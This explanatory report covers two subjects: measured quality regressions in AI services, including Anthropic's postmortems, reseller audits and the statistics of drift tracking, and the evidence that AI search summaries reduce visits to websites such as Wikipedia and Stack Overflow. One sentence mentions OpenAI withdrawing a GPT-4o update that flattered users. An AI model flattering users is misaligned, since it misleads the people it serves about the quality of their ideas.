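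Unofficial resellers did much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that sell access to well-known models without the providers' permission. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical questions correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through the three resellers tested.

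None of these audits found that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had secretly substituted one of its own models. But nobody outside these companies has a genuine copy of their closed models to compare with. An auditor can compare a closed service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but not the reason for it.

### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of quality problems. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers problems in the spring of 2026 with its coding tool Claude Code and two related products.

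| What went wrong | When | What it affected | Part played by speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 to September 4, 2025, with some repairs finishing on September 18 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | None reported |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | An attempt to make the software faster caused the fault |
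| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | August 25 to September 12, 2025 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The error lay in a shortcut that saved time |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Anthropic wanted shorter waits and lower token use |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Anthropic wanted to make resuming a session faster and cheaper |
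| A hidden instruction kept messages too short | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Anthropic wanted less wordy answers, which also use fewer tokens |

The misdirected requests of 2025 affected people unevenly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One person could therefore get many bad responses while a colleague noticed nothing, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

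Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The 2025 faults are consistent with that statement, since errors such as Thai characters in English answers save no money. But two of the three faults came from software designed to run faster, so efforts to improve efficiency contributed indirectly. Anthropic later replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

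Anthropic deliberately cut default reasoning in 2026, after its tests had shown that the lower setting was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. A message inside the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most never did. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Less reasoning saves computing for a provider that charges a flat fee and makes a subscriber's allowance last longer. Anthropic cited the longer allowance but didn't mention its own costs, so outsiders can't tell how much those costs mattered.

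Anthropic had knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers from the product's default setting. Its statement in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models may still be true of the models themselves. The deletion of Claude's reasoning, by contrast, was a bug that wasted computing. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, but the software did so on every turn, so Claude lost access to the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. The repeated deletions also stopped the software from reusing stored text, which probably used up users' allowances faster.

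Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests confirmed it. Weeks of internal testing found nothing wrong with the instruction to keep messages short, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo, an executive at the chipmaker AMD, had analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files. According to LeadDev, she found that Claude had gone from reading files before changing them to editing straight away. Such records are better evidence than a general impression, though they can't identify the cause. Several users cancelled their subscriptions over the decline, according to Fortune (2026).

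OpenAI has explained why it withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI also announced on X on July 29, 2026, that it had changed GPT-5.6 Sol after release. Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable account for Gemini. Anthropic's record may therefore look worse than its rivals' partly because it has disclosed more.

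### What a public tracker can detect

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run about 100 everyday tests on leading models each day and publish the scores. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 often swapped places at the top. An earlier trial in July suggested that Sol had got worse within days, shortly before OpenAI announced its changes. The timing is suggestive, but scores from so few tests also vary a good deal by chance.

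The number of runs a tracker needs on each date is roughly

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the usual success rate and d is the drop to detect. The two constants give the test an 80% chance of catching a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the usual success rate is near 70%, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 3,700 runs on each date.

| Runs on each date | Smallest drop a tracker can reliably detect |
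|---|---|
| 50 | 26 points |
| 105 | 18 points |
| 420 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 3,700 | 3 points |

A user who saves 50 old requests and runs them again can therefore detect a collapse in quality but not a modest decline. The 3,700 runs needed to find a 3-point drop would cost over $8,000 on each date, at the first section's hypothetical $2.25 per agent job. Repeating the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If only a tenth of the tasks have a different outcome on the second date, about 870 runs are enough to find the same drop.

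Short faults are even harder to catch. Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short lasted four days. A tracker running 105 tests a day would make 420 runs in that time, enough to detect a 9-point drop, but the drop Anthropic measured was only a third of that size. In the worst hour of August 2025, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. If those servers cut the success rate from 70% to 50%, the average fell by only 3.2 points, and a tracker would have needed more than 3,000 runs within that hour to detect the drop.

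The tracker also has to test the right product. None of the 2026 faults affected Anthropic's API, so a tracker that tested the API would have missed all of them. A tracker that checks 20 unchanged models every day at the 5% significance level will also raise one false alarm a day on average.

A provider is in a much better position because it can send thousands of requests to the old and new versions at the same time and compare the results. Anthropic's experience shows that this works only if the tests include the kind of task that the new version does worse.

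### Better models and harsher judges

The strongest evidence for rising expectations comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed.

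The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, so more critical newcomers can't explain the whole rise. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the wins stayed level, so voters could still tell which model was better.

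Harder requests could explain part of the rise. The researchers accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, but the voting records didn't include the prompts. The data also end in August 2024. They show that complaints can increase without any decline in the product, but Anthropic found real causes for the Claude Code complaints of 2026.

Over the same 16 months, the models on the site got much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

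More recent evidence also points to improvement between generations. When Anthropic gave both models the faulty code that had deleted Claude Code's reasoning, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one example, but it is consistent with how quickly developers on OpenRouter moved to newer models.

A product can improve from year to year and still get worse between releases. Suppose a new model completes 80% of a user's tasks, up from 65% for the one it replaced, and the provider later changes a default setting, which lowers this to 76%. The product is still 11 points better than it was last year, but 4 points worse than last month. Providers usually publish benchmark scores at release, so the public may see only the 80%. The user is used to 80% and notices the extra failures.

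New generations don't improve at everything, either. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive versions of open-weight chat models on tests of trustworthiness. The newer version scored lower in 47.5% of the comparisons, and the average change, up or down, was 8 points. Even a small change in the average score can hide many changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about 4 points between March and June 2023, but 12% of its answers were different, with some getting better and more getting worse.

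## AI answers in place of links: the effect on website visits

Most evidence on whether AI answers reduce website visits is about Google's AI Overviews, which appear on the same page as the links they may replace.

Someone who asks Google how long to boil an egg wants a number of minutes. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google's systems first check whether a summary would add to the ordinary results. If so, a model writes one from relevant web pages, and Google usually puts it above the first link, with a few sources beside it. The reader sees the number and stops there, so the sites that supplied it get no visit.

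Google loses little when people read its AI summaries instead of visiting websites. It earns money when someone clicks an ad, but not when someone clicks an unpaid result. If summaries replace only unpaid clicks, Google's search revenue stays the same while the websites lose readers. Google could gain if people search more because answers come faster, or if they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. However, it pays to generate the summaries and may lose some income from the ads it places on other companies' sites.

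### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured the effect with a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode whenever they searched. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown the second group an AI Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches with and without one. About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview.

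| Measure | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search that triggered a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Paid clicks per search that triggered a summary | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Organic clicks per search that triggered no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Summaries therefore reduced organic clicks by about 38%. The last row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small difference between the groups there could easily be chance. These figures come from the April draft. In the June revision, the averages were 0.37 and 0.62 and the fall was 39.8%, as PPC Land reported.

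The 38% applies only to searches with a summary. Of 1,000 searches, about 420 trigger one, so the loss is

420 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 97 visits

People who saw the summaries made about 525 organic clicks per 1,000 searches. They would have made about 622 without summaries, so websites as a whole lost roughly 16% of their visits from Google. The loss depends heavily on how often summaries appear. If they appeared on only 20% of searches, websites would lose about 46 visits per 1,000 searches instead of about 97.

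Nearly all of the loss came from summaries at the top of the page. There, people made 0.32 organic clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it, and the first ordinary result lost the most. Summaries further down had no measurable effect. These results don't establish that moving summaries down the page would restore much of the traffic, because Google chose their positions, and the searches that got a lower summary may have been different to begin with.

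The links inside the summaries did little to make up for the loss. In an article about their research, Agarwal and Sen reported that these links accounted for about 8% of clicks.

### Who took part, and for how long

The participants all used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had enough activity in their browsing history to qualify. The experiment left out phones, where the effect could be larger because a summary can fill most of the screen.

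The experiment also lasted only two weeks, and people might later learn to scroll past the summaries, as they learned to ignore irrelevant ads. Agarwal and Sen then swapped the two groups, so that people who had seen summaries no longer did, and vice versa. The results were similar among the roughly 60% of participants who had kept the extension. The researchers described this follow-up in an interview with Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. The similar results make it less likely that a hidden difference between the groups caused the original result, but they are little evidence about habits that take a year to form.

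Agarwal and Sen found no clear change in how often people searched. Participants who saw summaries made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and those who didn't made about 93. Search Engine Journal reported that Google, in its results for the second quarter of 2025, claimed summaries bring over 10% more queries for the kinds of searches where they appear. The experiment can't rule this out, because its margin of error runs from 12 fewer searches per person to 22 more.

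Even if Google is right, 10% more searches wouldn't make up for the lost visits. At 0.38 clicks each, 110 searches with summaries bring websites about 42 visits, while 100 searches without summaries bring 61. People would have to make about 60% more of these searches for websites to get as many visits as before.

### Did the summaries help users?

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The ratings were almost identical, at about 4 out of 5, whether or not people had seen summaries. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries divert traffic without measurably improving the experience.

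The survey ratings are weaker evidence than the click counts. A typical participant made about 41 searches that triggered a summary. If each summary saved 20 seconds, the total would be about 14 minutes over two weeks, which a person could easily forget when filling in a survey. Agarwal told Seufert that the survey might have missed small gains in convenience. More than 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so those without summaries had no reason to feel they were missing something. The ratings also don't show whether the summaries were accurate.

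However, the fact that people stopped clicking doesn't prove that they valued the summaries. They may just read whatever is at the top of the page. The survey results suggest that most people wouldn't miss the summaries much, but they don't show that the summaries are useless.

The survey could detect a large change in experience, since average satisfaction in the AI Mode group was only 2.9. This group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the group using ordinary Google. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, so the difference might have been greater if they had counted each question separately.

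Many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed another extension to get around it, so those who stayed aren't comparable with the other groups. They also had to use AI Mode for every search, even to find a website whose name they already knew. People who choose AI Mode for a suitable question may like it better and click less. TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026* cites research by Semrush, a marketing software company, in which 92% to 94% of AI Mode sessions ended without a visit to another site. In the experiment, 70% of AI Mode searches ended that way.

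### English Wikipedia compared with German and French

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated the effect on one large site, Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but hadn't brought them to Germany or France by the end of that year. The researchers therefore compared search-engine visits to English Wikipedia articles with those to the German and French versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024.

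Suppose an English article received 1,000 visits a month from search engines before the launch and 900 afterwards, while the German version went from 200 to 190. The German article lost 5%, so one would expect the English article to fall to 950 without any summaries. The estimated effect is the remaining difference:

(900 / 1,000) / (190 / 200) − 1 ≈ −5.3%

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affects both languages equally, such as a summer dip in reading.

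In the latest version of their paper, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that search visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.45% relative to German articles and 4.82% relative to French ones. Each comparison covered about half a million articles. Together, the estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month. Wikipedia has no ads, but the researchers estimate that a site with ads would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month from a fall of this size.

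These estimates are much smaller than Agarwal and Sen's 38% because they average over every visit from a search engine, including visits by people who never saw a summary. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google showed summaries on only some searches. For example, if 40% of the visits came from Americans, a third of their searches triggered a summary, and each summary cut visits by 38%, visits would fall by 5% overall, so the two studies can both be right.

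The size of the estimate depends on the comparison language. With Japanese as the comparison and data only up to July 2024, the estimated fall was 16.5%. An earlier version of the paper, which counted all page views and used Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, estimated a fall of about 15%. Every comparison shows a decline, but something else, such as faster adoption of ChatGPT, could have affected English readers more than readers of the other languages.

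Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much drift between the languages, unrelated to the summaries, would undermine their result. The decline remains statistically significant if the drift each month was at most 40% as large as the biggest monthly change before the launch, or 35% for French. If the drift was as large as that earlier change, they couldn't rule out that the summaries had no effect.

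### Pew's record of everyday searches

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, followed what 900 US adults did online in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reported in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that about 18% of the panel's searches produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without a summary |
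|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked a source cited in the summary on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

Google doesn't show summaries at random, so people may be asking different things when one appears. Questions and longer searches were more likely to trigger a summary. Chapekis and colleagues accounted for this and for differences between individuals, and still found that people clicked less when a summary appeared. They collected the results pages in April, after the searches had taken place, so they probably misclassified some searches. That would tend to make searches with and without summaries look more alike than they were. Google disputed the findings, calling the method flawed and the set of searches skewed.

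Agarwal and Sen's figures offer a rough check on Pew's approach. Among their participants who saw ordinary Google pages, organic clicks were 40% lower on searches with a summary than on searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). That is close to the 38% fall in the randomised comparison, so comparing the two kinds of searches directly would have given nearly the right answer, at least in their sample.

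### Are the remaining clicks better?

Google argues that websites mostly lose visits of little value. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that people were happier and searching more, that total organic clicks from Google were "relatively stable", and that their average quality had risen. She defined quality clicks as those where users don't quickly click back, in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*. She later said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

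If so, hiding the summaries should bring those short visits back. Suppose 100 searches with summaries lead to 37 visits, 7 of them bounces. Without summaries, the same searches would lead to 62 visits. If the additional 25 were all bounces, bounces would rise from 19% to 52% of visits.

In the June revision of their paper, Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed on the page. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. People seem to have been about as engaged on the additional visits as on the rest, which contradicts Reid's explanation, at least for American desktop users.

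Her claim about total clicks is harder to test. Total visits to websites can stay level even if visits per search fall by 16%, as long as the number of searches grows by about 18%. Search Engine Journal pointed out that only Google can verify the total and that it hasn't published the data. A stable total also wouldn't show that the summaries were harmless, because without them the growth in searches would have brought websites more visitors.

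*Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association, in which premium publishers typically reported 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Publishers have an interest in drawing attention to such losses, and the survey can't show how much of the fall came from AI.

### Chatbots take searches away from Google too

Google also has a defensive reason to answer questions itself. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared the browsing of 2,041 American households that started using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023 with that of households that started later.

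People's searches hardly changed for about five months after they started using a chatbot, then fell, eventually by 21.7%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. They asked search engines fewer questions but still used them to find websites by name. If half of all users cut their searches by this much, total searches would fall by about 11%. A search company that expects such a loss might prefer to keep people on its own page, even if AI summaries don't bring in more ad revenue.

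The effect on websites was uneven. Padilla and colleagues ranked sites by size and split them into four groups with equal traffic. The top group had seven sites, and the bottom group had about 4.5 million. Traffic to the bottom group fell by 41.8% among chatbot users, but traffic to the 500 largest sites showed no significant decline. Visits to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell too, but the researchers found no clear change for Wikipedia or Reddit. People also saw fewer display ads, the banners that many websites rely on for income, but no fewer search ads.

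These households adopted chatbots early and may not be typical. Some may have started using one because their work or studies changed, which would also have changed their browsing. Chatbots at the time almost never linked to websites, so today's versions could send them more visitors.

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people visit a wider range of websites after they start using chatbots, and that chatbots spread visits more evenly across sites than search engines do. This can be consistent with the losses for small sites, because the two studies measured different things. Someone who used to open ten pages on one gardening site might now open one page on each of three sites, visiting more sites but fewer pages in total.

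### An apparent gain for Reddit

Some sites may gain from Google's AI Overviews. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They used sexually explicit communities as a comparison group because Google keeps them out of AI Overviews but still lists them in its ordinary results. After Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the explicit ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%.

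The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities about opinions and personal experience as in those about facts. A summary can tell someone what a country's capital is, but a person who wonders what living there is like may still want to read the discussion. After Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, the extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared, and their extra gain in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%.

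However, a community can get more comments even while fewer people visit it. Explicit communities may also have changed for reasons unrelated to Google. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that different types of Reddit community were already drifting apart before ChatGPT existed, at rates comparable to the published estimates of AI's effects. It compared informational communities with hobby ones, so it doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, but the communities they compared may also have been drifting apart already.

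PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying that Google's AI Overviews had "yet to make a similar level of positive impact" to the old list of links. Huffman can see Reddit's traffic figures, but he also had a commercial reason to complain, because Reddit was reportedly considering ending a $60 million licensing deal with Google.

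### Searches that end without a click

In the first four months of 2026, 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click, up from about 60% in 2024, according to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click*. The click count used by SparkToro, which sells audience research software, includes clicks on ads and on Google's own services, such as Maps and YouTube, but excludes follow-up searches (Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026*). Search Engine Roundtable reported that 276 clicks went to the open web for every 1,000 searches.

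AI summaries could account for much of the increase SparkToro measured. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, summaries raised the share of searches without an organic click by 18 percentage points when they appeared. If summaries appear on 42% of searches, that adds about 7.6 points overall, which matches SparkToro's increase. But SparkToro found summaries on only a little over 20% of searches, and at that rate they would explain about half of the increase.

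The trend is uncertain because SparkToro's 2024 and 2026 figures come from different companies' user panels. SparkToro's founder, Rand Fishkin, called the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". The figures also exclude searches in Google's mobile app, where he thinks people click even less.

A search without a click can still succeed for the user. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of searches. They rated 53.2% of the searches without a click as successful, and 6.5% of those with a click as unsuccessful. The sample included more difficult searches than usual, so these aren't the rates for ordinary use. But they show why a rising zero-click rate is clearer evidence of harm to websites than to users.

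### More of the clicks go to ads

In some shopping searches, ads have taken a growing share of the remaining clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Clicks Shifting To Shopping Search Ads* (2026) gives figures that the search consultant Aleyda Solis compiled from Similarweb data for January 2025 and January 2026. Only the last column includes product ads, which show a picture and a price.

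| Searches about | Organic share of clicks | Text ads' share | Share of text and product ads together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 73% to 50% | 3% to 16% | 16% to 36% |
| Jeans | 73% to 56% | 7% to 16% | 18% to 34% |
| Greeting cards | 88% to 75% | 9% to 16% | 10% to 19% |
| Online games | 95% to 84% | 3% to 13% | Not given |

Ads' share of clicks would rise even if people clicked on as many ads as before, because organic clicks have fallen. But this probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose headphone searches used to bring 100 clicks, including 16 on ads and 73 on organic results. For those 16 ad clicks to make up 36% of the total, the total would have to fall to about 44, and organic clicks to 22. That 70% drop in organic clicks is far larger than the drop summaries caused in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. People probably clicked on more ads too, perhaps because Google showed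 more of them.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive (2026) seems to have found the opposite. It reported that on searches with an AI Overview, paid clicks fell by 68% and organic clicks by 61%. According to PPC Land, these were falls in click-through rate, the share of people who click on an ad or link after it appears, for 42 client organisations between June 2024 and September 2025. Total clicks can rise even when this rate falls. If Google replaces one ad that 10% of people click with four ads that 3% click each, the rate falls by 70%, but total ad clicks rise from 10 to 12 per 100 searches. Seer's figures and Solis's could therefore both be right. They may also differ because they cover different kinds of searches.

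Agarwal and Sen found no change in paid clicks, but their participants made so few that a moderate increase or decrease could have gone unnoticed. Google's Liz Reid has said that AI summaries reduce ad clicks on some searches but that growth in searches keeps ad revenue "relatively stable" (Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI Overviews*).

Google's accounts fit the idea that it can prosper while websites lose visitors. Its search revenue grew by 12% in the second quarter of 2025. UCLA Anderson Review noted that in the third quarter, search advertising grew again while revenue from the ads Google places on other companies' sites fell. But search revenue can also grow because Google raises ad prices or people shop more online. To isolate the effect of the summaries, Google would have to withhold them from randomly chosen users for many months and compare ad revenue and visits to other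 sites. Agarwal told Seufert that Google must have run such an experiment internally.

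## What happens to the people and sites that supply the content

AI answers depend on material that other people publish. Most of those people need readers, either for income or, on volunteer sites, because some readers later contribute or donate. Publishers and researchers worry that AI answers reduce visits, which leaves sites with less money and fewer contributors, so less new material gets written and later AI answers have less to draw on.

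| Step in the loop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI answers reduce visits | A randomised experiment and several other studies show this for Google |
| Fewer visits reduce income | Individual publishers report it, but other causes may have contributed |
| Fewer visits reduce the number of contributors | Wikipedia attracts fewer newcomers, but the decline began before ChatGPT |
| Less new material gets written | True of Stack Overflow, unclear for Wikipedia and large news sites |
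| Later AI answers get worse | Nobody has shown this |

### A site with a thin margin

Suppose a website gets a million visits a month from search, earns $10,000 from the ads on its pages and costs $9,000 to run. If 42% of its visits come from searches with AI summaries, and the summaries reduce those visits by 38%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the site loses

1,000,000 × 0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 160,000 visits

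Suppose a site earns about $10,000 and spends $9,000, including $6,000 on writers. If a fall in visits reduces its income by 16%, to about $8,400, its $1,000 profit becomes a $600 loss. The owner would have to cut writers' pay by 27% to restore the old profit. A modest fall in visits can therefore lead to a much larger cut in new material.

The loss depends on what the site writes about. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* tested 55,393 trending searches in the spring of 2026 and found summaries on 65% of those phrased as questions, but on fewer than 10% of the others. If 65% of the site's visits came from searches with summaries, its income would drop to about $7,500. If only 10% did, it would still earn about $9,600 and make a profit. The study also found display ads on at least half of the pages the summaries cited, so a lost visit often means lost income.

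### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The clearest evidence that people write less in public when they can ask an AI comes from Stack Overflow. Programmers posted about 60,000 questions and answers a week there before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and about 40,000 six months later. The site had been shrinking since 2016, but at the earlier rate a drop this large would have taken nearly three years.

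*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with its Russian-language version, a similar Chinese site and two mathematics forums. These were less exposed to ChatGPT, which was officially unavailable in Russia and China and still poor at mathematics. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The true effect may be larger, because some users of the comparison sites had probably turned to ChatGPT too.

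Visits to Stack Overflow fell as well. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compares the site's traffic with a combination of other large websites' traffic that had closely tracked it before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow got about a million fewer visitors a day than this comparison predicted, a shortfall of roughly 12%.

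The decline continued, and three years after ChatGPT's release the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend, according to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Extending an earlier trend over three years gives a weaker comparison than a group of similar sites, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

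When a programmer asks ChatGPT a question instead of posting it on Stack Overflow, neither the question nor the answer reaches the public web. This would happen even if Stack Overflow were doing well financially, so lost income doesn't explain the decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, perhaps because fewer people would see their answers. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers and 26% fewer questions with an answer the asker had accepted, in a simple comparison of the periods before and after ChatGPT's release.

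Other communities have held up better. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's forums for software developers, which they attribute to stronger social ties. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby ones and estimated that posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. The paper also criticises the Stack Overflow research, because a comparison with other websites can't exclude a cause that affected only Stack Overflow. The objection is fair, but Stack Overflow's decline steepened so soon after the release that ChatGPT is still the most likely main cause.

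### Were the lost questions worth having?

The web lost little if the questions programmers stopped posting had all been answered before, but the early evidence on this was mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear change in the votes that posts received, which suggests that good posts disappeared along with bad ones. Posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by a little over a fifth, those by experts by about 15%, and those by first-time users by only 8%. Burtch and colleagues, using a different comparison, found that newer users were the most likely to leave and that the remaining questions used longer words.

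Over a longer period, questions clearly became harder. Han and colleagues had a language model sort 54,600 questions about Python, a popular programming language, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They checked the model against 124 questions that four people had all rated the same way, so it may be less reliable on borderline cases. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites two other studies that also found harder or more complex questions.

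The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. Suppose programmers would have asked 100 questions without AI, 33 of them basic and 15 advanced. If the total falls by 80%, as it did across the 30 languages, and the new shares apply to the 20 that remain, only one is basic and about 11 are advanced. On these figures, nearly all the basic questions and about a quarter of the advanced ones have disappeared.

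The number of basic questions fell most clearly in topics that Stack Overflow already covered well. A model can learn almost nothing from the hundredth explanation of how to sort a list in Python, but a basic question about a new tool may produce the first public answer on the subject. People still bring new subjects to the site. For example, the share of Python questions about OpenAI's developer interface rose almost nineteenfold. Even repetitive questions had some value, because some of the beginners who joined the community by asking them later answered other people's questions.

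### Wikipedia has lost readers, but not edits

Wikipedia raises money through banners that readers see, and many of its editors started as readers who noticed a mistake. Human page views from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, warned this could mean fewer volunteers and donors. In an April 2026 draft plan, the foundation called the decline "a structural shift" (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026).

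Exact figures are hard to get because some crawlers imitate people. For example, a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to come from bots.

AI explains only part of the decline in new Wikipedia contributors, which began before AI could have affected it. *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025 (Henner, 2026). ChatGPT didn't exist for most of that time. Henner thinks that younger people read fewer articles and that AI has sped up a change already under way. Total edits grew by 37% over the same years, so Wikipedia now depends more on its existing editors.

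Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for a more direct effect by having GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular, fairly new Wikipedia articles and measuring how similar they were to the originals. If people were using ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, the articles it could reproduce well should have lost the most readers. In their first six months, these articles got about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the trend in the other articles. They also got about seven fewer edits a month, but this could be due to chance.

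Most of the gap came from a rise in views of the other articles. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the articles it reproduced badly were probably more often about recent events and may have attracted readers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Lyu and colleagues accounted for when each article was created, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared 12 language editions and found that visits rose after ChatGPT's release, though generally by less in languages whose speakers could use it. Together, the studies suggest that ChatGPT took some readers from Wikipedia early on, but they don't establish that people wrote less for it as a result.

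### How large news publishers responded

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) examines 30 large news sites. About three quarters of them used robots.txt to block an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. The paper compares sites that had just blocked AI crawlers with sites that hadn't yet or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, the sites had about 7% fewer visits than expected.

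The lost visits don't seem to have come only from the blocked bots, because a panel of American households showed a similar fall. However, the household estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. After about 20 weeks, the overall estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no fall.
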